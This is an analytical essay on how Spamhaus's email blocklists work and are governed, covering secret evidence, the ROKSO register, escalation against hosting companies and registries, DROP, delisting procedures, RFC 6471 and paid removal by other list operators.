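Networks supply much of the PBL themselves, so Spamhaus doesn't have to judge anyone's conduct for those entries. Spamhaus tells internet providers that it is "polite" to list their home customers' address ranges, and that spammers will find those ranges less attractive once they can't use them to reach networks that follow the PBL. A household that wants to run its own mail server may disagree with its provider's choice, but the list allows exceptions for properly configured servers at fixed addresses.

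The DBL relies on a reputation score for each domain. Stith calls the score a "grayscale" and says that context matters to the decision and that many factors affect the score. Registration data is one of them. A DNS query can only show whether a domain is listed, so Spamhaus has to choose a cutoff. Stith's slides don't give the cutoff or the weight of each factor. Software makes most of the entries, according to Netcore Cloud, though researchers also add and remove some by hand.

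Another of Stith's cases shows how manual listing can lead to automatic listing. Investigators found by hand that a range of 1,024 addresses on the network of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI was hosting malicious material, and put the range on the SBL. They then discovered thousands of domains there, all of them scams, and the scammers kept registering more. Adding each domain by hand was too slow and left victims unprotected. So the researchers stored the details of every domain they had seen on the range and looked for shared attributes. Once they found a pattern, the software gave any new domain that fitted it a bad reputation and listed it.

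The investigators in effect made one decision about a pattern, and the software applied it to every domain that matched. Stith says that all automated entries follow the same policy as manual ones, which is reassuring only if the pattern is narrow enough. Scam sites often share cheap registrars and name servers with thousands of legitimate sites, so a pattern based mainly on those features would list many innocent owners' domains that no person had reviewed.

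### Secret evidence

Spamhaus usually knows more about a listing than it tells the listed party. For CSS listings, it doesn't provide samples of the spam, though it may give more information if a machine has been compromised. An SBL record includes the reason for the listing and often details of the addresses or domains involved, but Spamhaus may withhold the messages.

The main reason is to protect the traps. A spammer who finds out which addresses are traps can delete them and keep mailing everybody else, which is called listwashing. Spamhaus says that some internet providers help spammers do this by passing complaints on to them without checking that the underlying problem is fixed. Blacking out the recipient's address in a sample isn't always enough, because the sender may have put a different tracking code in every copy. The exact criteria are sensitive for a similar reason. NordSpam,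 a smaller list operator, refuses in its *Policy* to disclose them because they might give spammers hints on how to avoid a listing.

The harm falls on people who can't tell what they have done wrong. In January 2011 Jeffrey Lyon, who helped run the hosting company Black Lotus, complained to the NANOG mailing list that Spamhaus had listed a block of 2,048 of his company's addresses. Lyon (2011), in *Request Spamhaus contact*, said he had seen no record of any spam and was certain none had come from his network. In his view, Spamhaus was punishing thousands of customers because a "top secret formula" predicted that a few of them would spam in future. He had written to Spamhaus five hours earlier and had no answer. By his estimate, receivers had rejected tens of thousands of messages in the meantime.

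Herrin (2011) looked up the SBL entry and found a long list of addresses and domain names. He picked one domain at random, `canadian-rx-store.org`, and confirmed with a single web request that Lyon's network was hosting it. He told Lyon that he had work to do before criticizing others too much, and warned him about the legal risks of helping unlawful prescription drug scams. Another operator, Tom Hill, said a host should be able to match a domain or address to a customer's account fairly easily.

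Herrin clearly had the stronger argument, but he didn't answer the whole complaint. Anyone could check the website once Spamhaus had named it, but the spam advertising it wasn't public, so Lyon had to take Spamhaus' word that it existed. One dubious pharmacy also doesn't explain why Spamhaus listed 2,048 addresses. A company on the CSS is in a worse position than Lyon was, since it gets neither the spam nor a list of suspicious sites.

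There is a little evidence on what happens when Spamhaus shares more. In a comment reproduced alongside Word to the Wise's *ROKSO lawsuit settled* (2015), a Spamhaus volunteer who used to deal with email service providers, companies that send bulk mail for clients, describes giving one of them a report on its trap hits. The company had been about average, but it "turned around their entire business" and about three years later was among the two or three strictest in the industry. The volunteer gave similar reports to a number of others, and in many of those cases the spam fell for a while and then rose again, often to a higher level than before. The volunteer blamed managers who would not impose rules on paying customers.

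This is the recollection of one person, who worked for Spamhaus. Still, it suggests that evidence helps companies that want to fix the problem and does little for the rest, and Spamhaus can't easily tell in advance which kind it is dealing with. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable policy towards spammers but a bad one towards honest senders, and Spamhaus has to apply it to both. Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to count. Spamhaus says it has extremely few false positives, but nobody outside can check a sample of listings against the evidence.

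### The 2026 rule on server names

In the autumn of 2026 Spamhaus introduced a rule about server names that applies to everyone who runs a mail server, whether or not they send spam. A sending server gives its name with the HELO command or its newer form, EHLO. In DNS, an A record gives the address for a name, and a PTR record gives the name for an address. In the simplest correct set-up, a server at 192.0.2.99 announces itself as mail.example.com, the PTR record for 192.0.2.99 gives mail.example.com, and the A record for mail.example.com gives 192.0.2.99.

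Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* state that, "starting in November 2026", it is gradually introducing a requirement that every sending address have "a valid HELO, a reverse DNS (PTR) record, and a matching A record". The name a server announces must resolve to the address it connects from and stay the same across connections. Failure to meet these requirements "can result in IPs being listed" on the CSS or the XBL.

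Spamhaus announced the change in a blog post on 21 October, less than two weeks before the roll-out began, according to Generator Labs' *Spamhaus Now Requires HELO and rDNS*. Enforcement is due to spread over several months, but Spamhaus has not published dates for individual senders. Generator Labs sells blocklist monitoring, so it has an interest in worrying people, but its account of who will have trouble is plausible. Customers of Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 needn't do anything, because those companies run the mail servers. The rule will mostly affect machines that people don't usually think of as mail servers, such as an office scanner that emails documents directly, or a web server that sends password resets and identifies itself as `localhost`. Several servers that share one public address may also fail, because each uses a different name.

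All of the requirements existed before as advice. Receivers have checked these records for years and counted faults towards a spam score. Spamhaus already tested for them when someone asked to be removed from the CSS, and treated faulty settings as one sign of trouble among several. Now it may list an address for a fault alone.

This is a pretty good rule for mail servers. A competent administrator can comply in a few minutes, and a lot of infected machines will fail it. But it has moved somewhat away from the definition of spam. A scanner that emails documents to its owner's own staff hasn't sent unsolicited bulk mail, yet it may now risk appearing on a list of spam sources or hacked machines.

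The rule also shows where Spamhaus' power comes from. Zen includes both the CSS and the XBL, so receivers that reject every address in Zen will start enforcing the new rule without deciding to, and most of their administrators may never hear of it. They chose Zen because it blocked spam, and Spamhaus has since changed what a match can mean. Spamhaus has no separate code for addresses that are badly configured but otherwise harmless, so an administrator who dislikes the rule could ignore the codes for the CSS and XBL, but would then let in the spam that those lists stop.

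Some senders can't comply without help, because only whoever controls a block of addresses can set its PTR records. *Spam Wars Chronicles* (Anfalovas, 2024) describes an address-leasing business that stopped letting customers edit these records by default and began checking for customers who changed them often. Fewer of its ranges appeared on the SBL afterwards, but customers complained, and more of them reversed their card payments. An honest customer of such a company now needs the company's help to meet Spamhaus' requirement.

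The business then began checking its customers' identities. A list of addresses is of limited use for this, because a spammer applying for a new account doesn't yet have an address there.

### ROKSO, the register of people and companies

Spamhaus once published the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO). Because it identified people and companies, it is the nearest precedent for a shared list of customers whom hosts should refuse. Steve Linford started it in October 2000. O'Reilly's *Spamhaus Takes on Sue You Net*, a chapter from a history of the early spam wars, says that he wanted to shame the biggest spammers in public and give internet providers a shared file for checking new customers.

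To be listed in the register, a spammer had to have been thrown off at least three internet providers, or more than three according to Word to the Wise. The register began with 25 entries and later grew to more than 200. Each record described the spammer's business and included spam samples, aliases, business addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. A host could search the register for an applicant's details to see whether any belonged to someone other hosts had already removed.

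The threshold of three terminations was clever because Spamhaus did not have to rely only on its own opinion of a person. Three companies had each given up a paying customer, which companies don't usually do without a reason. But providers act on SBL listings, so all three terminations could in principle result from a single Spamhaus finding, and they would then add no evidence beyond that finding. How often this happened is unknown.

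Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* says that many internet and email service providers consulted the register when vetting customers. In 2012, Ramasubramanian advised other operators, "If a company has a ROKSO record, you don't want to host them." The register also affected existing customers, because Spamhaus might list networks connected to a ROKSO entry even if no mail had come from them. Part of Lyon's complaint in 2011 was that Spamhaus expected him to check Black Lotus' customer database against ROKSO, and that he didn't have the staff to do it.

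Matching is hard because spammers don't give their real names. The O'Reilly chapter describes how a volunteer investigated one spammer in the autumn of 2000. The man had registered domains under several false names, and searches for those led nowhere. But he had registered one domain under his real name, and a search for that turned up a newspaper article about his earlier career as the leader of a neo-Nazi group. A mistake also exposed Stellar Group more than twenty years later. A more careful operator might have stayed hidden in either case, so the quality of a register of names depends on investigators' luck in connecting the names to each other.

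Screening also depends on hosts wanting to turn spammers away, and some didn't. Within weeks of ROKSO's launch, a spammer leaked a contract between AT&T and Nevada Hosting to one of Linford's volunteers. AT&T had agreed to host websites for the company, knowing that spam would advertise them, as long as the spam itself went out through somebody else's network. Such deals were known as "pink contracts", after the colour of Spam, the tinned meat. Linford published the contract in the ROKSO section of his site. The story was on the front pages of technology news sites within a day, and AT&T blamed a rogue salesperson.

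A second contract, between the network company PSINet and a spammer's firm, CajunNet, was even more explicit. PSINet agreed to supply a fast line for commercial email "in mass quantity" and forward any complaints to the spammer, who paid a non-refundable deposit of $27,000 because of the risk. Neither AT&T nor PSINet would have learned anything useful from a background check, because each already knew what its customer did. The publicity embarrassed both companies but did not end such deals. In 2004 Spamhaus still ranked UUNET, by then part of MCI, as the most spam-friendly provider because of its deals with known spammers.

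Spamhaus also had to decide whether it was willing to use the PSINet contract as evidence. The copy was unsigned, and the man who supplied it admitted taking it from a spammer's computer without permission. Linford and his volunteer hesitated to publish it, and Linford instead gave it to a reporter, who got both companies to confirm that it was real. Spamhaus later worked with leaked data on a much larger scale. The security researcher Chris Vickery found that the bulk mailer River City Media had exposed its internal data on the internet, and he shared it with Spamhaus and the news site CSO. They spent months going through it, according to Word to the Wise, and Spamhaus added the company's network to ROKSO in 2017 when the story came out.

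As with the other lists, Spamhaus did not publish all its evidence. Word to the Wise says that records often took a lot of research, some of it kept private, and that anyone who disputed a record faced a fairly high burden of proof. This matters more for a person than for an address, because a person can't easily get a new name, while the owner of a listed address can move to another. A record that labels someone a spammer is also more clearly an accusation than the code 127.0.0.2. Two men listed on ROKSO sued Spamhaus for libel and later dropped the case. Spammers could leave ROKSO after six months without spam.

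Spamhaus also kept a fuller version for the police, with evidence, logs and information about the illegal activities of hundreds of spam gangs. Having two versions makes sense because a host only needs to know whether to accept a customer, while a prosecutor needs material that will stand up in court, and publishing that material would warn the suspects.

The public ROKSO register was still online in June 2023, but Spamhaus no longer publishes it. When Stith described Spamhaus' free resources to network operators in October 2024, he included advice on avoiding fraudulent sign-ups, network statistics, and DROP, but not ROKSO. Spamhaus' website still describes the operator of one scam as a "ROKSO-listed" spammer. It is unclear why the public register closed, though the risk of libel suits and the difficulty of publishing personal details under European data protection law are both plausible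 reasons. It is also unclear whether the police still get their version. A host can still check the addresses and domains that a new customer brings, but it can no longer look up the customer in a public Spamhaus register.

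## How listings put pressure on hosting companies

An SBL entry blocks an abuser's mail at the receivers that use the list, but the abuser's server keeps running until the hosting company turns it off, and the host may prefer to keep a paying customer. Spamhaus therefore sometimes pressures the host by widening the entry from the abuser's IP addresses to others that belong to the host, a practice known as escalation.

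### Escalation step by step

Blocklists describe address ranges with a slash and a number. The number is how many of an IPv4 address's 32 binary digits are fixed. A /32 is a single address, while a /24 leaves eight digits free and so contains 2^8, or 256, addresses. Each time the number falls by one, the range doubles in size.

Suppose that a hosting company owns 203.0.113.0/24, and that a customer at 203.0.113.20 is running a phishing site. An escalation goes roughly like this:

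1. Spamhaus lists 203.0.113.20 and emails the host.
2. The host ignores the email, or moves the customer to 203.0.113.77 and reports that it has solved the problem.
3. Spamhaus widens the entry to 203.0.113.0/25, which covers 128 addresses, and later to the whole /24 or to the host's other ranges.
4. Receivers that follow the SBL start refusing mail from the host's other customers, who have done nothing wrong.
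5. Those customers complain to the host, and some threaten to leave.
6. The host stands to lose more than the phisher pays, so it removes the phisher, and Spamhaus withdraws the listing.

Stith told operators that four things trigger an escalation: the host fails to resolve an issue, is dishonest about resolving it, doesn't respond, or refuses to act. He called escalation a last resort and said there are very few, but gave no number. The "no response" trigger covers both a small company that never reads its abuse mailbox and a bulletproof host that throws complaints away.

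Outsiders also cannot easily tell which wide listings are escalations. In *Notes from a Senior Editor*, an undated column for the news site Linux Today, Turner describes how his mail began to bounce although his server had sent no spam. Spamhaus had listed a range of 128 addresses that included his. Turner called his hosting company several times, the company evidently did whatever Spamhaus wanted, and the listing disappeared after nearly three days. He suspected that Spamhaus had blocked innocent users so that their complaints would push the host to remove the spammer.

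Steve Linford of Spamhaus gave Turner a different reason. He said a phisher impersonating two banks was using several addresses across the range, and Spamhaus didn't have time to work out which other addresses he controlled. On this account, Spamhaus made the listing wide to contain the phisher, and the pressure on the host was incidental. Linford may well have been right, but Turner lost the same mail either way. If Spamhaus doesn't count cases like this as escalations, "very few" could be true and still leave out many bystanders.

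### The Austrian domain registry, 2007

The best documented case involved Nic.at, which is Austria's domain registry rather than a host. It keeps the master record of domains ending in .at. In spring 2007 a Russian gang known as Rock Phish began registering .at domains for fake banking sites. The phishing researcher Gary Warner counted 69 such domains after 17 April, according to The Register's *Austrian domain registrar 'aids' phishers* (2007). The gang had favoured Hong Kong's .hk domains until the registry there began to clean up.

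Spamhaus normally went after the companies hosting the sites. But phishers of this kind ran their websites and name servers on hacked machines and switched between them quickly, as Weimer (2007) explained to the German registry's mailing list in *Richtlinien gegen Phishing-Domains*. This made it practically impossible to stop them through IP addresses or internet providers. Only the domain stayed the same, and many registries had started deleting such domains without much formality.

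Nic.at refused. Its legal department told Warner to take up any problem with the domains' owners. Warner replied that the owners' details were false and that the gang had paid with stolen credit cards. Nic.at wanted proof that the owners did not exist, and suggested that he send them a registered letter, at his own expense, to show that it could not be delivered. This made little sense, because a phishing site can do most of its damage before a letter arrives. Spamhaus sent people to Vienna to talk to the registry, but they could not persuade it either.

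On 13 June 2007 Spamhaus listed 192.174.68.0/24, a range of 256 addresses, for "knowingly providing services to spammers". The entry, which Weimer copied into his message, included six sample domains, the oldest in use for eight weeks. In the entry, Spamhaus told nic.at to set up channels for professional investigators and review its policy on phishing domains.

Nobody claimed that the registry's own addresses had sent spam. Nic.at said that deleting the domains would break its terms and Austrian law. *Blocklists & Politics* (Carothers, 2007) includes an account by a reader in Vienna, who wrote that nic.at then moved to new addresses and Spamhaus blocked those a few hours later. Spamhaus ended the block on 21 June because, it said, the phishing pages were gone. It kept a symbolic listing for the registry, at an address that no machine used.

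The pages disappeared about eight days after the listing, but it is doubtful that the listing was the reason. Nic.at said it hadn't removed any domains. It said the companies hosting the pages had finally acted, and that it had referred Spamhaus to them from the start. Linford said many of the domains were now suspended. He also relayed reports that others were still live at nic.at, and credited other registrars and hosts with taking those sites down.

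Spamhaus lost some goodwill over the listing. The association of Austrian internet providers warned its members about Spamhaus' "overreaction". Six years later, operators were still arguing about the case on a European mailing list. One of them, Wilfried Woeber, called the listing bullying and said Spamhaus had discredited itself by knowingly disregarding local law. Someone signing as srs (2013) replied that the phishers had also been disregarding local law, in massive quantities.

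That is a fair point about the phishers, but it doesn't answer Woeber. If Austrian law forbade nic.at to delete a domain without proof, pressure could not make doing so lawful. Whether the law did forbid it was a question for an Austrian court. Spamhaus prides itself on not interpreting national laws when it defines spam, but here it had to assume something about Austrian law, because it was demanding that an Austrian company do something the company believed was illegal.

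### A2B Internet and CyberBunker, 2011

In 2011 Spamhaus put pressure on A2B Internet, a company one step further from the abuse. A2B was the upstream provider that connected CyberBunker, a Dutch host, to the rest of the internet. CyberBunker advertised that it would host anything except child pornography and material related to terrorism.

According to *SpamHaus v. CyberBunker*, an opinion piece from the anarchist think tank C4SS, Spamhaus found a spammer at CyberBunker and pressed A2B, CyberBunker's provider, to disconnect the whole company. A2B cut off only the spammer. Spamhaus then listed all of A2B's addresses, including those of every other customer, though the number of addresses is unclear. A2B then gave in and dropped CyberBunker, and later filed an extortion complaint with the Dutch police. No prosecution seems to have followed.

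The case raises a real problem with the triggers, though C4SS exaggerates when it compares the listing to the bombing of Hiroshima. Whether A2B had failed to resolve the issue depends on what the issue was. A2B had resolved it if it was one spammer, but had done very little if it was a host that would always find another. Spamhaus took the second view, and later events suggest it was right about CyberBunker. In 2021 a German court convicted several people who had run CyberBunker's later data centre, in another former bunker, of forming a criminal organisation.

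A2B's other customers had no way of knowing any of this. They had only chosen a provider that also sold CyberBunker a connection. The further up the chain of providers Spamhaus applies pressure, the more people it affects who have nothing to do with the abuse, and the more powerful the company that must respond.

### Two much larger companies

In October 2013 Spamhaus listed 113.96.0.0/12, a range of 1,048,576 IP addresses belonging to the Guangdong network of Chinanet, which is part of China Telecom. Chinanet quickly noticed and worked with Spamhaus to clear the listing, according to *Spamhaus Shows What's Next For Block Listing* (Piscitello, 2013). Dave Piscitello was then vice president for security at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

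He was most interested in how few people had objected. He took this to mean that the SBL's users were tired of dealing with a provider's problems one incident at a time and had decided that blocking the whole provider did more good than harm.

A less flattering explanation for the silence is that most of the receivers that followed the SBL were probably outside China and got very little mail they wanted from Guangdong. The people whose mail bounced were mostly in Guangdong and weren't likely to complain in the American trade press. Had Spamhaus listed a million addresses belonging to a big American mailbox provider, receivers would have noticed within the hour, and many would probably have switched off the list. The silence shows that receivers lost little, but the listing could still have done considerable harm to people in Guangdong.

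The case shows that escalation can get a very large company's attention, but it is less clear what Chinanet did in response. Piscitello doesn't describe the abuse that led to the listing or say how much of it stopped.

The most recent case, which is still going on, involves Scaleway, a French cloud company that rents out servers, including ones with GPUs, and hosts websites and email. On 1 December 2026 it told customers that Spamhaus SBL listings were degrading mail delivery from two of its hosting products, according to a notice copied in outages.live's *Email deliverability degradation due to Spamhaus SBL listings* (2026). A day later, Touil's *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* (2026) reported that the listings covered several address ranges and affected some customers with dedicated addresses. Customers pay for a dedicated address partly to avoid sharing a reputation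 with strangers, and a listing of the whole range removes that benefit.

The number of addresses and the outcome aren't known yet. It also isn't certain that this was an escalation. Spamhaus may have widened a listing because Scaleway was slow to act on reports, or it may have found abusers in each of the ranges.

Two days later, Scaleway had a second problem because UCEPROTECT, another list operator, had listed several of its address ranges and its entire network (AS12876). Scaleway said it was "fully mobilized" to fix this, according to outages.live's *Email deliverability degradation due to UCEPROTECT Level 2 and Level 3 listings* (2026).

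Scaleway had been much more relaxed when UCEPROTECT listed the same network in January 2021, after changing its policy, and refused Scaleway's request for an exemption. Scaleway looked into the effects for about two weeks and decided to do nothing, explaining in *UCEPROTECT ASN Blacklist* (2021) that the list was "mostly unused". A list operator can widen an entry, but the host will feel no pressure if receivers don't follow the list. Scaleway does warn customers about Spamhaus, saying in its help page *Getting delisted from Spamhaus* that a listing there will affect their mail.

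It is unclear why Scaleway took UCEPROTECT more seriously in 2026. More receivers may use the list now, or Scaleway may have been nervous because customers were already complaining about the Spamhaus listings.

### DROP and bulletproof hosts

Escalation through the SBL does little to pressure hosts that don't care about email. A criminal who can't send mail from an IP range can still use it to control infected machines, set up fake accounts or host illegal material. DROP covers ranges like this, and the networks that follow it refuse all traffic from them, not only mail.

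When a network operator loads DROP into its firewalls or routers, its users can't open websites in the listed ranges, and infected computers on the network can't fetch instructions from servers there. If enough networks do this, the host has almost nothing left to sell. But unlike escalation, DROP doesn't depend on persuading the host, because it protects a network's users even if the host never gives in.

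DROP is a blunt tool. Spamhaus changes its entries fairly rarely, so a cautious operator can compare each new version with the last and have a staff member approve the differences before they take effect. This is practical for a short list of the worst ranges but would be unworkable for the CSS. Spamhaus merged a separate extended list, eDROP, into DROP in April 2024.

Early in December 2026, Spamhaus used DROP and the SBL against a network posing as the Japanese telecoms company NTT. *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* (Touil, 2026) reported that the network had hijacked about 150,000 addresses, meaning it had told other networks to send it traffic for addresses that belonged to others. Most of these addresses were in two /16 ranges, of 65,536 addresses each, belonging to the German company Siemens.

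Trying to persuade the host was pointless here because the fake network was itself the abuser, so refusing all its traffic was clearly sensible. But a listing applies to an address range no matter who is using it, and these ranges still belong to Siemens. To use them, Siemens will presumably have to take them back and then get them off both lists.

Governments have begun to recommend similar measures against bulletproof hosts, but without making any particular list compulsory. In November 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from several allied countries, published *Bulletproof Defense*. The guidance advises internet providers and other network operators to compile lists of malicious addresses and networks from shared threat intelligence, and to use them to filter traffic. It warns them to avoid disrupting legitimate activity, since bulletproof hosts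 often rent addresses from ordinary companies and mix their traffic with legitimate traffic.

In the guidance, the agencies also ask internet providers to tell their customers about the filters and let them opt out. This is a good idea, and it goes further than most mail operators do with the SBL, since few people know which blocklists their mailbox provider uses. It doesn't help innocent businesses inside a blocked range, because they can't opt out of other people's filters. The agencies also want providers to vet new customers and agree on common codes of conduct, so that bulletproof hosts find it harder to rent addresses.

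### Is it wrong to harm bystanders on purpose?

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham argued against escalation in *The Destiny of Blacklists* (2005), after it affected his own site. He wrote that filters relying on the SBL were marking as spam any email that mentioned `paulgraham.com`. Yahoo hosted his site, and Spamhaus had listed both a spammer's IP address there and a second one shared by thousands of Yahoo's online shops. Yahoo hosted tens of thousands of sites, and by his account Spamhaus accused two of them of spamming.

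Graham objected to calling people like him collateral damage, because that would mean the harm was an accident. He said MAPS had blocked innocent people to put pressure on their host, a tactic he called "strictly speaking, terrorism". Spamhaus, he said, had started out promising to list only real spammers but had since adopted the same tactic.

The word is too strong, since nobody was threatened with anything worse than bounced email, but Graham was right about how escalation works. In the example at the start of this section, the host removes the phisher because its other customers complain that their mail bounces. Without that harm, the host would have no new reason to act. The harm is therefore a means of pressure rather than a side effect, except in cases like Turner's, where Spamhaus really was trying to contain somebody. Spamhaus can still reasonably say that it regrets the harm, or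 that the host could end it at any time.

The usual defence of escalation is that a host collects rent from a spammer while other networks pay for filtering and phishing victims lose their savings. Van Eeten's team found that reporting abuse to providers didn't reliably change this. Escalation gives a host's customers a reason to care about the abuse and moves some of the cost back to the host, which can most easily stop it.

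Piscitello adds that a receiver's decision to block affects only users on its own network. He calls the result "closer to a neighborhood boycott than a domain seizure". He expects customers to abandon badly run hosts for better ones, which would give hosts a lasting reason to behave.

This argument is only partly convincing. It leaves out the senders, who never agreed to the rules, as Perritt objected in the case of MAPS. Customers also can't easily avoid a bad host if they only learn of the problem when their mail stops. A small shop choosing a hosting company looks at the price and is unlikely to have heard of the SBL. Moving a website and its mail to a new host takes time, so even a shop that does everything right may lose several days of orders.

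John Reid of Spamhaus had a better argument. He told Graham that some hosts take on as many honest customers as they can to look legitimate. He said Spamhaus tried hard to avoid listing honest people, and listed such a host in full only if it "tells us or shows us in no uncertain terms" that it would keep its spammers. If Spamhaus promised never to list an innocent customer, a bulletproof host could protect itself by giving a few charities free web space, so Spamhaus has to accept some harm to bystanders to be able to list such hosts.

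But this argument justifies escalation only against hosts that really are using their customers as cover. CyberBunker fits it best, since it openly advertised that it would host nearly anything. Even in that case, most of the bystanders were customers of A2B, which had removed the spammer when asked. Yahoo fits it badly because it was an enormous company with a reputation to protect, and two spammers among tens of thousands of sites look more like the result of slow abuse handling than a deliberate business strategy.

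In the nic.at case, Spamhaus listed the registry's own address range, so it was mostly pressing the company whose policy it objected to. Graham's complaint therefore has less force here than against the Yahoo listing, but the case doesn't clearly support the defence either, because nic.at says it never gave in. The Chinanet listing drew the most impressive response from a host, which supports the defence, but it also involved the largest number of possible bystanders, which supports Graham. The Scaleway case could support either side, depending on whether the company had ignored earlier reports.

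On the whole, the defence is convincing when a host has refused to act on clear evidence and the listing grows in small steps. It gets weaker as the listing spreads to companies that have merely been slow, or that do business with the offender. Spamhaus' triggers are roughly right, but Spamhaus also decides whether a host has met them. Graham's last complaint was that there is "no one to watch the watchers". Receivers could provide that check by dropping a list that escalates too readily, and Graham says many left MAPS for that reason. But the silence over Guangdong suggests that they seldom drop a list for the sake of strangers.

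## How listings are removed and mistakes corrected

A business included in a wide SBL listing because of another customer's spam can't ask Spamhaus to remove the listing. Only the internet provider responsible for the addresses can request removal. The other lists are easier to leave, and many entries expire without a request.

### Getting off each list

| List | When an entry expires | Who can ask for removal |
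|---|---|---|
| SBL | Spamhaus gives no period | The provider responsible for the address |
| CSS | Normally three days after the last detection | Whoever runs the address, online, a limited number of times |
| XBL | Some time after the malicious behaviour stops | Whoever runs the address, online |
| PBL | Doesn't expire, but the owner of a mail server can get a one-year exemption | The mail server's owner, online, or the network for whole ranges |
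| DBL | When the domain no longer meets the criteria | The domain's owner, online, with no guarantee of success |
| ROKSO (while public) | Didn't expire | The listed party, after six months without traceable spam |

According to Spamhaus' contact page, *CONTACT CENTER*, the online address checker is "the only path to resolution" for a listed party. Removal is always free, and paying customers get no influence over it. Spamhaus Technology, which sells the data, says the non-profit project alone controls what goes on the lists.

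Getting off the SBL takes the most work. The administrator of the listed server has to fix the problem permanently and explain the fix to the provider's abuse desk. If the provider is satisfied, it emails the SBL team to explain exactly how it ended the abuse. If the spammer had a dedicated server, Spamhaus suggests that the host disconnect it, clear the customer's DNS records, stop accepting their mail and take their name off the address registration. These steps make it harder for a host to claim it has removed a spammer when it has only moved them to another server.

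Spamhaus alone decides whether to remove an SBL entry. Palisade's guide for senders, *Email blocklist · The Spamhaus Project*, notes that Spamhaus publishes no fixed processing time. Spamhaus deals only with the provider, which makes sense if the aim is to make the provider act. But the providers most likely to attract wide listings handle abuse slowly or not at all, so their innocent customers have to rely on companies poorly suited to represent them.

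Removal from the CSS and XBL is much faster because software will catch a machine that is still misbehaving. Spamhaus allows "no-questions-asked removals" from the CSS, within limits, and relists an address immediately if it detects the problem again. Chronic abusers can stay listed for more than three days.

Quick removal is convenient for someone who knows what went wrong. In *Slightly OT*, a message to users of the Exim mail server, Arcus (2024) described an address that had appeared on both lists. He already allowed only the mail server to send mail directly out of the network. He checked the set-up and got the address delisted twice, but it was soon listed again, and he concluded that he "must be missing something". He couldn't keep it off the lists because Spamhaus doesn't provide samples of the spam behind a CSS listing.

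A PBL exemption has stricter conditions, although a PBL listing doesn't imply wrongdoing. The address must be static, meaning it doesn't change, and must belong to a mail server with matching forward and reverse DNS records. Spamhaus also requires the requester to use an email address at the server's own domain, not one from a free service such as Gmail. The exemption takes effect in about 15 minutes, but Spamhaus revokes it immediately if it detects spam. The network operator that owns the address range can forbid exemptions, in which case the customer has to persuade the operator.

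Spamhaus removes a domain from its blocklist as soon as it approves the request, though some receivers may take up to 24 hours to update their copies. It may block people who use the removal form too often. Its guidance says that an unknown domain starts with a "poor" reputation. This is hard on a new business, which can only improve its reputation by sending mail that people accept.

ROKSO was the slowest list to leave. According to Word to the Wise, Spamhaus did not accept ordinary delisting requests for it. After six months without spam, the listed party could ask for a review, and Spamhaus would retire the record if the spam had stopped. In all the successful cases the blog's author knew of, the listed party had left the email business or radically changed its practices. Six months is a long time for a company that depends on sending email, but a shorter period would have let a spammer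 wait out the listing between campaigns.

### What RFC 6471 asks for

Lewis and Sergeant (2012) wrote the nearest thing to a common standard for list operators, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, which network engineers usually call RFC 6471. It came from the same research body as Levine's specification for lookups, and nobody enforces it.

The RFC lets list operators choose their own criteria but requires them to publish those criteria and follow them. Even "spite listings", in which an operator lists people who have insulted it, are acceptable if the operator discloses the practice. An operator that lists more addresses than it has evidence against must say so. Operators don't have to reveal their exact algorithms, so Spamhaus can comply while keeping the details of the XBL and DBL secret. The RFC also recommends that operators keep a record, preferably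 public, of the reasons for every listing, leaving out anything that would expose a spamtrap.

Listings should normally be temporary. Automated lists can let entries expire very quickly, because they will soon catch an abuser who starts again. Entries for known bad actors may last much longer. People should periodically review the entries they made by hand. Lewis and Sergeant add that, in their experience, some automated lists make more mistakes as time passes since the last detection, because an address may have a new owner by then.

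A list operator should reply to a removal request within two days and must reply within seven. It may stop replying once it has told the applicant that further discussion won't lead to removal. This exception is large because the operator decides when to use it. If the listed party meets the published conditions, the operator should not add new ones.

The RFC favours "no questions asked" removal for lists that detect abuse quickly, on the grounds that a few wrongly removed addresses hardly affect a list's performance, while quick removal corrects mistakes and keeps small disputes from growing. The CSS follows this advice closely. The SBL restricts who may ask for removal, which the RFC advises most operators against because checking applicants takes an impractical amount of effort. That is less of a problem for a list with tens of thousands of entries than for one with millions. The lack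 of a published deadline is harder to excuse. Spamhaus may well answer most providers within two days, but applicants cannot hold it to that.

List operators also make mistakes in bulk, and the RFC asks them to be ready to delete every doubtful entry at once. Suped's *troubleshooting unexpected spamhaus css listings and delisting confirmation email issues* reports that a database fault produced a wave of wrong CSS listings, which Spamhaus later cleared. The confirmation emails senders needed for delisting were arriving late or not at all, partly because so many people were requesting them. The normal procedure couldn't handle a mistake on that scale, so Spamhaus had to correct the listings in bulk.

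### Paying to get off a list

RFC 6471 allows a list operator to charge receivers for access but forbids charging listed parties for removal or for "faster handling". It recommends that receivers avoid lists that charge for either. This rule was contentious. CircleID's *Conflict Over Efforts to Develop a Best-Practices Document for Blacklist Operators* relayed a report of a "rake fight" over paid delisting in the group drafting the RFC.

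UCEPROTECT is the best-known list operator that sells faster removal. *UCEPROTECT Scam*, a post by the website security company Sucuri, quotes its terms. An address on the Level 1 list is removed free after seven days without abuse, and an owner who doesn't want to wait can pay 89 Swiss francs, about $100. UCEPROTECT says expiry is free because it needs no manual work, whereas outside companies process the paid removals.

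UCEPROTECT's defenders on the RIPE anti-abuse mailing list, a forum for European network operators, argued that this isn't charging for removal, because anyone can wait instead of paying. Ale, another participant, replied that UCEPROTECT also sells whitelisting, which has the same effect as delisting. Whitelisting cost 25 francs for one month or 90 for two years. The defence is weak in any case, because a shop that can't email its customers for a week has an emergency and would be paying to end it.

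The fee also gives the list operator a bad incentive. A spammer can abandon a listed address and rent another, so those most willing to pay are legitimate businesses that need their mail to work today. A wrong listing may therefore earn more than a correct one. The incentive is stronger when the operator lists whole ranges, because one decision can create hundreds of potential customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. This doesn't prove that UCEPROTECT lists addresses in order to sell removals, but outsiders can't tell whether a wrong listing was an honest mistake, and the operator has little financial reason to reduce wrong listings.

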